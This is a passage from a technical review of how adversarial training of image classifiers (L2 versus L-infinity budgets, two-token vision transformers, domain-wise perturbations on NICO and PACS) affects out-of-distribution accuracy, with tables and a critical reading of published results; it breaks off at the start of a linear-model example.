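Adversarial training instead improved accuracy on one dataset, Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours. After training on four hospitals, the ERM model scored 94.1% on the fifth and the model adversarially trained at 8/255 scored 95.3%, about a fifth fewer errors. CORAL, a standard method for domain generalization, also scored 95.3%. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the gain to a similarity between pixel perturbations and the differences between hospitals. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results on corrupted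 images, where adversarial training helped most against pixel noise.

Within PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues found that the visual difference between domains did not predict how well robustness carried over to the unseen domain. They measured this difference with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's activations on two sets of images. Photographs were the most distant from the other three styles, yet robustness carried over to them best. The experiment measured certified robustness, meaning correct answers that are guaranteed to hold under small changes to the image, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy without attacks.

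### Artwork, sketches and difficult photographs

Several companion test sets for ImageNet help to separate one kind of domain change from another:

- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same classes.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary ResNet-50 models misclassify.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.
- The conflict stimuli give one object the texture of another, so accuracy on them measures how far a model relies on shape.

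Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained a ViT-B/16 vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet and tested it on all of these. They used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and two PGD steps of 2.5/255 each. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns are for a single network that can run in clean or adversarial mode.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Two-mode network, clean mode | Two-mode network, adversarial mode |
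|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6 | 76.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.4 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 28.0 | 12.4 | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.9 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.4 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| Conflict stimuli | 30.5 | 59.5 | 39.8 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 64.5 | 55.4 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

Purely adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 raised accuracy by 7.8 points on artistic renditions and 5.7 on sketches. It lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet itself, 6.6 on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 and 15.7 on ImageNet-A.

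The 29-point gain on the conflict stimuli suggests that these differences arise because adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape and less on texture, as earlier work cited by Alhamoud and colleagues found. This should help with sketches, which keep an object's shape but discard its texture. In difficult photographs, texture is still informative, so a model that has learned to ignore fine detail loses useful evidence.

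This explanation also fits PACS, where the domains are artistic styles and adversarial training barely reduced accuracy. It fits OfficeHome less well, because that dataset also mixes artwork with photographs but accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Differences in training could also matter. The PACS and OfficeHome models were trained on several styles, which may have discouraged them from relying on texture. Their adversarial training also began only after ordinary training on ImageNet, whereas the transformer was trained adversarially from the start.

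### Separate parameters for clean and perturbed images

The two-mode network gains on artwork and sketches without losing accuracy on photographs. It extends the idea of AdvProp, which normalizes clean and adversarial images separately. Rebuffi and colleagues divide the parameters into a shared set $\psi$ and two small sets, $\phi_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and minimize

$$\alpha L(\psi,\phi_{\mathrm{clean}},x,y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\psi,\phi_{\mathrm{adv}},x+\delta,y).$$

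Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the clean loss, not the step size. In the table above it is 0.4, so the adversarial loss has the greater weight.

Each small set of parameters can be a single vector. A vision transformer processes one learned vector, the classification token, alongside the vectors for the image patches, and exchanges information between them. Rebuffi and colleagues use two such tokens, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, which adds only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. Their final classifier uses only the patch vectors, so the token affects the answer only by changing how the network processes the patches.

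The clean token is trained only on clean images and the adversarial token only on perturbed ones, while all other parameters are trained on both. At test time, the network normally uses the clean token, so it can process photographs in the way that suits unperturbed images. Adversarial training usually lowers ImageNet accuracy, and this network's accuracy is 5.5 points lower when it uses the adversarial token.

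Training never pairs the clean token with a perturbed image, so any benefit in clean mode must come through the shared parameters. Clean mode still keeps 6.5 of the 7.8 points that purely adversarial training gains on artistic renditions, and it beats purely adversarial training on sketches. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that, at intermediate values of $\alpha$, the first-layer filters contained circle and star patterns that were absent after purely clean or purely adversarial training.

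Xie and colleagues, who developed AdvProp, argued that clean and adversarial images need separate normalization statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues contradicted this in experiments with a ResNet-50. A version that shared the statistics but had separate scale and offset parameters for the two kinds of image matched AdvProp's accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. Normalization methods that use no batch statistics still failed when the two kinds of image shared every parameter. Separate trainable parameters seem to be what matters, but Rebuffi and colleagues have no theory of why so few are enough.

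It is harder to say how much separate parameters add to OOD accuracy. A fully shared transformer trained on the mixed loss scored 82.4% on ImageNet, just below ordinary training, and 0% under attack. Its attack search had failed through catastrophic overfitting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. Pyramid adversarial training, Herrmann and colleagues' method of perturbing an image at several scales, worked in a fully shared transformer. It averaged 58.9% over the seven test sets in the table and a version of ImageNet with revised labels, compared with 55.8% for ordinary training, so separate parameters are not essential for improving OOD accuracy. They do help, since the best blend of the two tokens averaged 61.2%.

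Separate tokens also do not make up for a poor attack. Rebuffi and colleagues used them with two one-step methods, with steps of 5/255 and 6/255. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 81.3% and 81.0%, below ordinary training, and accuracy under attack was zero. Two PGD steps gave 83.6% on ImageNet with an equal mix of losses, as did five smaller steps. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the one-step perturbations stopped fooling the adversarial mode and so no longer provided useful training for the shared parameters. One-step attacks worked for Kireev and colleagues, whose best radii were much smaller.

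The two tokens can also be blended after training:

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\mathrm{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

Blending works somewhat like changing the radius without retraining. Moving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.2 points, to 55.6%, but lowered it by 2.3 points on ImageNet and 14.8 on ImageNet-A. The best average, at $\beta=0.9$, was only 0.05 points above clean mode. Blending is therefore useful mainly when the designer knows the target images will be artwork. Averaging two independently trained networks in the same way works badly, and accuracy on ImageNet was below 2% for six of the nine blends tried.

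### L2 and L-infinity on the same test sets

Rebuffi and colleagues also trained the two-token network with L2 attacks at radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8. These radii are comparable to their L-infinity radius of 4/255, because at this image size an L-infinity ball of that radius has the same volume as an L2 ball of radius about 2.9. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training with an equal mix of losses. For each method, it uses the blend of tokens with the best average.

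| Test set | Ordinary training | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 28.0 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 47.9 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.4 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Conflict stimuli | 30.5 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Average of all eight sets | 55.84 | 60.56 | 59.89 |

The average includes ImageNet and its relabelled version, which involve no domain shift. Without them, the average is 46.1% for ordinary training, 52.1% for L-infinity adversarial training and 51.3% for L2 adversarial training.

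Both norms improved accuracy on every set, and the difference between them was small compared with the gain from either. L-infinity led by 1.6 points on artistic renditions and 1.0 on sketches, while L2 was slightly ahead on the two sets of new photographs. The largest gap, 2.5 points, was on the conflict stimuli. L-infinity training may encourage reliance on shape slightly more than L2 does, but single runs are not enough to establish this.

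The search tried four radii for L2 and only one for L-infinity, which favoured L2. But each L2 radius was twice the one before, and a finer search might have closed the gap. Lowering the weight on the clean loss from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the L-infinity average from 60.56% to 61.23%, a gain of 0.67 points, which is the same as the gap between the norms. Kireev and colleagues found a gap of similar size on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but with L2 ahead.

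Changing how the attack works also made little difference to accuracy. With separate tokens, pyramid attacks averaged 60.5%. Targeted L-infinity attacks, which push an image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, averaged 59.6% after a search over three radii.

### The best radius differs between datasets

For smaller datasets, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a smaller transformer from scratch with two tokens at four L-infinity radii. They measured clean-mode accuracy, in per cent, on the ordinary test sets, so these figures show the radius's effect on accuracy before any domain shift.

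| Dataset | Ordinary training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48 | 99.56 | 99.67 | 99.68 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.63 | 96.68 | 97.07 | 97.00 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21 | 80.88 | 81.02 | 80.97 | 81.27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.88 | 98.38 | 98.14 | 97.83 | 96.18 |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 65.24 | 67.08 | 67.27 | 67.32 | 65.97 |
| RESISC-45 (aerial images) | 94.03 | 95.09 | 95.20 | 94.86 | 94.12 |
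| DMLab (simulated 3D rooms) | 55.66 | 58.94 | 57.99 | 57.81 | 53.64 |

The best radius ranges from 1/255 to 8/255 depending on the dataset, but on several datasets accuracy changes little near the best radius. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies at all four radii are within 0.4 points of one another. Radii of 1/255 and 2/255 improved accuracy on all seven datasets, while 8/255 reduced it on SVHN and DMLab.

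Separate tokens change the usual trade-off. Kireev and colleagues' standard residual network lost 1.8 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255, while the two-token transformer gained 2.1. Part of the difference probably arises because vision transformers tend to do poorly on small datasets without pre-training, so the added regularization had more to correct.

### Does accuracy on the original test set predict OOD accuracy?

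A designer without target data can still measure accuracy on the original test distribution. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 706 robust models to examine how well this predicts accuracy after a shift. Most were trained with one of three perturbation budgets: L-infinity at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (396 models), L2 at 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (239) and L-infinity at 4/255 on ImageNet (56).

The CIFAR-10 tests covered the 15 common corruptions and four natural shifts. Two of the natural test sets are new collections of similar images, a third takes images of the same classes from ImageNet, and the fourth, CIFAR10-R, contains artistic renditions. Among the L-infinity models, a linear fit on original accuracy explained 97% of the variation in average accuracy on the natural shifts, and 83% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR10-R alone.

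OOD accuracy, the average of the results on natural shifts and corruptions, rises with original accuracy at nearly the same rate under both norms. Fitting lines to the scores that Li and colleagues list gives a slope of 1.17 for 20 L-infinity models and 1.18 for 19 L2 models, so each extra point of original accuracy goes with about 1.2 more points of OOD accuracy. For a model with 91% original accuracy, the lines predict an OOD accuracy of 73.5% under L-infinity and 74.3% under L2.

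That gap of 0.8 points could reflect the budget as well as the norm, because the L2 models trained with a smaller budget. Their radius was 0.5, while an L2 radius of 0.84 would match an L-infinity radius of 8/255 by volume. One training recipe on the list appears under both norms with the same large network. Its L-infinity model scored 93.3% on original images and 76.0% after shifts, and its L2 model scored 95.5% and 80.0%. Based on the fitted slope, the L2 model's higher original accuracy accounts for about 2.7 of the 4.0 points separating the two models after shifts. The rest could come from the norm, the smaller budget or chance.

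Two models trained for corrupted images scored higher still, despite having almost no resistance to attacks. One of them, by Kireev and colleagues, reached 94.8% on original images and 80.4% on shifted ones, about 1.7 points above the L2 line. This advantage was to be expected because corruptions make up half of the score, but it does show that a model can score well without being able to resist attacks.

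On ImageNet, the network and the training recipe can affect accuracy on shifted images more than the norm and radius do. Among the listed L-infinity models, a plain vision transformer scored 73.0% on the original images and 42.4% on shifted ones, while a convolutional network scored 72.7% and 38.2%. Another plain transformer of the same size as the first, trained by a different group, scored 72.8% and 39.9%.

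These lines describe models that share a budget, so they are not a safe guide for choosing a radius. A budget can lower original accuracy and still raise OOD accuracy, which could not happen if the lines held across radii. For example, purely adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer by 5.8 points but raised its accuracy on artistic renditions by 7.8. Li and colleagues also found relatively weak correlations for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast, and these weakened further when they excluded the poorer models. Original accuracy is therefore least reliable as a guide for several of the shifts that adversarial training helps or hurts most.

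### A budget used only in pre-training

A designer can also apply the perturbation budget while pre-training on a large dataset, then fine-tune on clean images from the target task. Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet models transferred better than ordinary ones. Alhamoud and colleagues, whose own models lost accuracy, attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which gives the model access to the target data.

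Rebuffi and colleagues found that the form of pre-training affects accuracy. They pre-trained transformers on ImageNet at an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and fine-tuned them without attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SUN-397, RESISC-45 and DMLab. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, in per cent. The result for the two-token network uses the better of its two tokens as the starting point.

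| Pre-training | Fine-tuning the final classifier only | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Purely adversarial | 73.4 | 87.3 |
| Two tokens | 79.3 | 88.4 |

Purely adversarial pre-training lowered accuracy by more than five points when only the final classifier was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning all the weights removed that deficit, but adversarial pre-training still had no average advantage, with small gains on three datasets and losses on SUN-397 and RESISC-45. This is less favourable than the result of Salman and colleagues. The experiments used only a radius of 4/255, so they don't show whether a smaller one would have transferred better.

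The two-token network did best in both cases. When Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights, starting from the adversarial token gave 88.4% accuracy, against 88.3% from the clean token. When they trained only the final classifier, the clean token led by 6.6 points. The accuracy lost to the perturbation budget in pre-training matters more when the designer can adapt less of the model to its target.

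## What did the norm comparison in domain-wise adversarial training find?

Xin and colleagues found almost no difference between the norms once each had a suitable radius. On NICO, where animals and vehicles swap backgrounds at test time, their domain-wise method scored 72.6% with L2 perturbations and 72.5% with L-infinity perturbations. Ordinary training scored 72.1%, and each figure is uncertain by about 1.6 points. Surprisingly, the best radii were very different. The best L2 radii were between 0.01 and 0.1, while the best L-infinity radii were between 0.1 and 1, which allow perturbations at least 388 times as long in L2 distance.

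### One perturbation per training domain

The method, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), starts with a random perturbation for each training domain. It then repeats four steps for every domain in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images from the domain.
2. Move the domain's perturbation one gradient step, of size $\alpha$, to raise the average loss over the batch.
3. Project the perturbation back into the L2 or L-infinity ball.
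4. Add the new perturbation to every image in the batch, clip the pixel values to their legal range, and update the model on the result.

Training on NICO lasts 8,000 iterations, so the perturbation can move far from its starting point even though it is updated only once per batch. On NICO, Xin and colleagues also capped each image's loss at 2, which keeps a few badly misclassified images from dominating the updates to the perturbation they share with the others.

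At small radii, both sample-wise training and DAT act like a penalty on the input gradient $g$, but they average at different points:

$$\text{sample-wise: } \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_q \qquad\qquad \text{domain-wise: } \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_e\, g\big\|_q$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over domain $e$. DAT averages the gradients before taking the norm, so sensitivities that differ in sign between images cancel. Suppose two images have the gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3). Each gradient has an L2 norm of 5, so the sample-wise penalty is $5\varepsilon$. The average gradient is (4, 0), so the domain-wise penalty is $4\varepsilon$, and sensitivity to the second pixel adds nothing to it.

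Xin and colleagues expect the background to remain after this averaging because photographs of animals on grass share a broad green area, while the animals differ in shape and texture. But the loss's sensitivity to the background can also cancel out across images. If a model associates grass with animals, more green lowers its loss on an image of an animal and raises its loss on an image of a vehicle.

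A linear classifier with two classes shows when this happens. Let $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ be its output, $y$ the label (1 or −1) and $r = y\,(1-\sigma(y f(x)))$ its signed error, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The input gradient is $-r w$, so the domain-wise penalty is

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q\,\big|\mathbb{E}_e[r]\big|.$$

This is zero in any domain where the errors on the two classes balance, however much the classifier relies on the background, so neither norm has any first-order effect there.

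### The link to invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features on which one final classifier is optimal in every training domain. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a scale factor and asks whether changing that factor would lower a domain's loss. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there, and the method adds a penalty. For two classes, the two penalties are:

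$$\text{IRM: } \big(\mathbb{E}_e[r f(x)]\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{DAT: } \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_e[r\,\nabla f(x)]\big\|$$

The IRM and DAT penalties both average a signed error over the domain and then take the size of that average. IRM weights the error by the model's output, and DAT weights it by the output's sensitivity to the pixels. Xin and colleagues therefore describe the IRM penalty as the square of a reweighted DAT penalty. The resemblance is loose, since either penalty can be zero when the other is not. The two match, up to a constant and the network's bias terms, if each domain contains a single image and the perturbation multiplies all its pixel values by the same factor. Such a perturbation is usually not the worst one in the ball. The argument is also no reason to prefer one norm over another.

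### Comparison with ordinary and sample-wise training

The main comparison uses L2 perturbations throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Universal training uses one perturbation for all domains together.

| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 42.6 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.2 ± 0.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 42.0 ± 1.8 |
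| Sample-wise adversarial | 57.9 ± 0.4 | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.3 |
| Universal adversarial | 58.7 ± 2.3 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 80.7 ± 0.4 | 41.9 ± 1.8 |
| DAT | 68.4 ± 2.0 | 72.6 ± 1.7 | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 42.7 ± 0.7 |

DAT beats ERM on all four datasets, but only the gain on Colored MNIST is large, and that gain depends on selecting models with data from the test domain. The other three gains are half a point or less. Xin and colleagues took the ERM figures from earlier benchmark studies, so small differences in training could explain these gains. They also ran DAT on six datasets in DomainBed, a standard test suite for domain generalization, where DAT averaged 71.2% and ERM 70.9%.

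The average on PACS combines larger changes in both directions. Compared with an ERM model that Xin and colleagues trained themselves, DAT raised accuracy from 72.9% to 77.6% on sketches and from 74.2% to 77.6% on cartoons, but lowered it from 94.7% to 92.6% on photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues' sample-wise training also helped with sketches and hurt with photographs, so sharing the perturbation does not seem to remove that trade-off.

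DAT beat sample-wise training by 2.1 points on NICO, but the two methods searched different radii, and DAT's lead may come from its smaller radius. DAT searched L2 radii from 0.01 to 0.1, while sample-wise training searched radii from 0.1 to 1. In a separate test with radii from 0.1 to 1 and the same range of step sizes as sample-wise training, DAT scored only 66.6%, compared with 70.5% for sample-wise training. Even in that test, the methods differed in more than the sharing of perturbations, because sample-wise training took ten attack steps per batch and DAT took one.

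Universal training is a fairer comparison, because it was tuned over the same ranges as DAT on NICO. DAT scored 3.5 points higher on NICO and 9.7 points higher on Colored MNIST. Training a separate model on each domain and combining their predictions by vote did no better, with 60.8% on NICO and 58.2% on Colored MNIST. These results support keeping a separate perturbation for each domain within one model, although the 3.5-point gap on NICO is less than twice its combined uncertainty.

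Xin and colleagues also tested the background explanation directly. They trained on images in which each object had a background from its own class, then tested on images with backgrounds from random classes. DAT scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%. The test set has 4,185 images, so the difference is about 29 images. With a test set of that size, accuracy varies by about 0.7 points through sampling alone, so the result is weak evidence that DAT ignores backgrounds.

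### Batch size

DAT requires the average gradient over a whole domain but estimates it from one batch at a time. The random error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the error. Xin and colleagues found that accuracy on PACS correlated positively with batch size, which they interpreted as support for perturbing at the domain level.

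Better gradient estimates could plausibly explain the correlation, but the plot cannot separate their effect from other causes. The hyperparameter search chose the batch size at random, along with other settings. Larger batches may also help ordinary training, and the plot includes no ERM models for comparison.

### The two NICO tables

Each row below covers a range of radii and step sizes. Xin and colleagues chose models using a validation domain that differs from both the training and test domains, then measured test accuracy. The third column gives the ratio between the ends of the two ranges, and the ratio in a particular run could differ from it by up to a factor of ten.

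| L2 radius | Step size | Step as a share of the radius | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1/100 | 72.6 ± 1.7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1/10 | 72.0 ± 2.1 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 | 68.9 ± 1.5 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1/100 | 71.2 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1/10 | 66.6 ± 1.7 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 69.4 ± 0.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1/1,000 | 64.6 ± 0.3 |
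| 1 to 10 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1/100 | 67.9 ± 2.0 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 1/10 | 67.4 ± 0.4 |

The L-infinity test has only three rows. The fourth column gives, for each radius, the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by that radius.

| L-infinity radius | Step size | Step as a share of the radius | Largest L2 length | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
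| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1/10 | 0.39 to 3.9 | 68.5 ± 0.2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1/10 | 3.9 to 39 | 67.9 ± 2.4 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1/100 | 39 to 388 | 72.5 ± 1.6 |

The best L2 row is also the DAT result in the main comparison. The best of nine noisy results tends to be too high, so if Xin and colleagues chose this range after seeing the test accuracies, the half-point gain over ERM would be an overestimate.

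### Does the radius matter more than the step size?

Xin and colleagues conclude from the L2 results that a radius above 0.1 starts to damage the features that carry over to new domains. They consider the step size less important and recommend setting it between a hundredth and a tenth of the radius.

The L2 results do suggest that large radii hurt. Averaged over step sizes, accuracy falls from 71.2% to 69.1% and then 66.6% as the radius grows. If the ± values are standard errors, as is usual with DomainBed, the total fall of 4.5 points is about four times its standard error. The threshold of 0.1 is less certain. With small steps, radii of 0.1 to 1 scored only 1.4 points below the best row, which is within the uncertainty. (In the text, Xin and colleagues describe a fall from 72.9% to 67.9%, but the highest accuracy in their table is 72.6%.)

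The claim about step size has weaker support. Changing the step size moves accuracy by 3.7 points (from 72.6% to 68.9%) within the best range of radii, and by 4.6 and 3.3 points within the other two. These differences are about as large as the 4.5-point difference between the smallest and largest radii. The effect of the radius also depends on the step size. As the radius grows, accuracy falls from 72.0% to 71.2% and then to 64.6% with steps of 0.001 to 0.01. With steps of 0.01 to 0.1, it falls from 68.9% to 66.6%, then rises to 67.9%.

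A step of a hundredth of the radius gave the best result in every range of L2 radii. The results give little support for a step of a tenth of the radius, which did worse than a step equal to the radius for radii of 0.1 to 1.

Xin and colleagues conclude that L-infinity perturbations work well if the radius is "sufficiently large", but the ratio of step size to radius changed along with the radius. The steps were a tenth of the radius in the two weaker rows and a hundredth in the best row. No row combines a small L-infinity radius with relatively small steps.

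When perturbations are compared by L2 length, two of the three L-infinity results agree with the L2 results. L-infinity perturbations with maximum lengths of 0.39 to 3.9 gave 68.5%, and those with maximum lengths of 3.9 to 39 gave 67.9%, similar to the results for L2 radii of 1 to 10. Only the result for the largest L-infinity budget differs. If an L2 perturbation of length 10 destroys useful features, one of length 39 or more should destroy more of them, so damage from an excessive radius cannot fully explain the results.

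### Possible explanations for the large L-infinity budget

Xin and colleagues did not investigate the mismatch, so the explanations below are hypotheses. Their paper doesn't link to any code, which leaves some important details unclear.

The perturbation may have stayed far below the radius. Xin and colleagues update it with one step of gradient ascent but don't specify whether the step uses the gradient's signs, a normalized gradient or the raw gradient. If it uses the raw gradient, 8,000 iterations with step sizes of 0.001 to 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 8 to 80 times its average gradient. For every value to reach a limit of 0.1 with the largest step size, the batch gradient would need an L2 norm of about 0.49 and the same direction throughout training. For every value to reach a limit of 1 with the smallest step size, the norm would need to be about 48.

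Raw gradients are plausible because slightly earlier work from the same laboratory used them. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues update their domain-wise perturbations with the raw gradient, averaged over the batch. Their preprint, *Improving Out-of-distribution Robustness by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, plots accuracy on NICO at L2 radii from 0.25 to 500. Sample-wise training lost a lot of accuracy at large radii, while domain-wise training kept its accuracy.

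On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, no two images of this size are more than 388 apart, so a radius of 500 sets no limit at all. A model could hardly have kept its accuracy if the perturbations had used that freedom. The plot also conflicts with the L2 results of Xin and colleagues, in which radii of 1 to 10 did clear harm. (The published version labels its plot L-infinity, while the text still describes an L2 norm.)

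One difficulty with this explanation is that accuracy differs by 4.6 points between the last two L-infinity rows, which have the same step sizes. If the perturbations could reach neither radius, they should have been similar. However, the difference is only 1.6 times the combined standard error. A repeat of the experiment could test the explanation by recording the final length of each domain's perturbation.

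Alternatively, the network may learn to ignore a large perturbation because it changes little between model updates. Every image in a domain carries the same pattern. If a step is a hundredth of the radius, the perturbation needs 200 steps to cross the ball, and the model updates after each one. The model may be able to treat the pattern as a constant offset and learn from the rest of the image. This would explain why relatively small steps did best, but not why the smallest steps relative to the radius gave the lowest accuracy in either table, 64.6%.

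Much of a large L-infinity perturbation could also be random. If the method uses sign steps, a pixel value with no consistent gradient still moves by the full step each time, in a direction that varies from batch to batch. After 8,000 random steps, it would typically be 0.09 from its starting point with a step size of 0.001, or 0.9 with a step size of 0.01, before projection. Random changes do much less harm than worst-case changes of the same length, so the L2 length of such a perturbation would exaggerate its effect.

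Clipping explains little because it cannot shorten the perturbations enough. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 1 in every value would still have an average length of about 224 after clipping. Such a perturbation would also turn every value into 0 or 1 regardless of the image, leaving the model nothing to learn from. This is another reason to doubt that the perturbations used the upper end of the L-infinity range.

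Input scaling could make the budgets less extreme than they appear. DomainBed normally standardizes its images, which stretches the 0-to-1 scale by a factor of about 4.4. If Xin and colleagues applied perturbations after that step, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 would mean about 6 grey levels instead of 25. The L2 budgets would shrink by the same factor, so the mismatch between the norms would remain unless the two experiments used different scales.

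The high L-infinity result may be partly due to chance. It is 4.6 points above the best result for L2 radii of 1 to 10, or 1.8 times the combined standard error. The accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) on NICO varies about as much between experiments. Wang and colleagues report 69.7%, 70.7% and 73.2% in different tables, though how they chose the training settings also differed somewhat.

The small L2 budgets also suggest that chance explains the differences in accuracy. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 0.1 spread evenly over an image changes each value by 0.07 of a grey level. Kireev and colleagues found that sample-wise perturbations of about this size changed accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images by less than a point. It seems unlikely that the step size of an even weaker, shared perturbation could lower accuracy on NICO by 3.7 points. If differences that large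 occur by chance, the standard errors are too small and the tables cannot show which radius is best under either norm.

Chance and untested radii seem the most likely explanations, and both could be true. The best results under both norms are close to ERM's, as they would be if the perturbations had little effect in those runs.

### Related domain-wise methods

The closest thing to a second test of domain-wise perturbations on NICO is the slightly earlier work of Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DAT. They proposed two methods. Multiple-perturbation adversarial training (MAT) mixes $k$ perturbations into one for each domain:

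$$\delta_e = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\delta_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1, \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The other method, LDAT, builds each colour channel of the perturbation by multiplying two thin matrices. Each channel therefore has low rank, so a few row and column patterns determine the whole perturbation. Wang and colleagues expect such perturbations to match backgrounds like grass and snow, which consist of repeating parts.

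On NICO, MAT scored 74.2%, LDAT 74.4%, ERM 73.2% and sample-wise training 69.7%. The gains over ERM are again smaller than the uncertainty, which is at least 1.5 points for each score. The appendix to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* gives NICO results for six values of $k$ and six ranks, with most training settings fixed. MAT beat the ERM score of 69.7% at four values of $k$, while LDAT beat it at only one rank, by 0.3 points. Both methods used a single L2 radius of 0.1 on NICO, with step sizes fixed at 0.1 for MAT's perturbations and 0.01 for LDAT's matrices, so the results don't show which norm or radius is best.

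MAT shows how easily a search setting can change the effective budget. A mixture of perturbations from one ball always lies in that ball and can be any point in it, so MAT has the same perturbation set as DAT, and $k$ affects only the search. If the weights stay roughly equal, one update moves the mixture $1/k$ as far as it would move a single perturbation, and the random starting perturbations largely cancel.

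A large $k$ should therefore bring MAT close to ordinary training, and the results on Colored MNIST fit that. With $k$ between 5 and 20, MAT scored 65.4% on the domain where the colours mislead. With $k$ at 200, 500 and 1,000, it scored 34.9%, 25.6% and 23.4%, compared with 28.1% for ERM. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of low-rank structure, but a perturbation that barely moves would produce the same pattern.

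Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for domain-wise perturbations. They consider a linear classifier with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, which takes the values $\beta$ and $-\beta$ and agrees with the label with probability $p$. Under ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's relative reliance on the spurious feature rises with $p$. They show that this bound need not keep rising when the perturbation is shared and meets a certain condition.

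That condition is hard to meet because its terms imply that the perturbation must push the spurious feature against the label by at least about 80% of $\beta$. Wang and colleagues describe the perturbation as small compared with $\beta$. A shared perturbation that pushes against the label for one class pushes towards it for the other, so it can meet the condition for only one class. Reliance on the spurious feature can also keep growing after its lower bound stops rising. The theorem therefore does not explain why an L2 radius below 0.1 would help on NICO, where replacing grass with snow changes an image by far more than that.

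## When does the norm make a model rely more on spurious features?

In simple linear models, L2 adversarial training tends to increase reliance on spurious features, while L-infinity training can increase or reduce it, depending largely on whether the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature (the one that determines the label). Trained image models show a similar but less clear difference between the norms.

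### Two features and two attacks

A simple example has two labels, 1 and −1, and two features. The core feature always points to the right label, apart from random noise, and the spurious feature usually does. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum. The worst L2 attack pushes each feature against the label in proportion to its weight, while the worst L-infinity attack pushes both by the same amount.

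Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the L-infinity radius is 1. The L-infinity attack shifts each feature by 1 unit, a shift of length √2, or about 1.41. An L2 attack of the same length shifts the features by about 1.34 and 0.45.

For example, suppose the first feature averages 3 for one class and −3 for the other, the second averages 1 and −1, and both are equally noisy. If both features agree with the label throughout training, weights in the ratio 3 to 1 are best for clean data. The table gives the averages for the positive class.

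| Training data | Stronger feature | Weaker feature | Weaker as a share of stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 33% |
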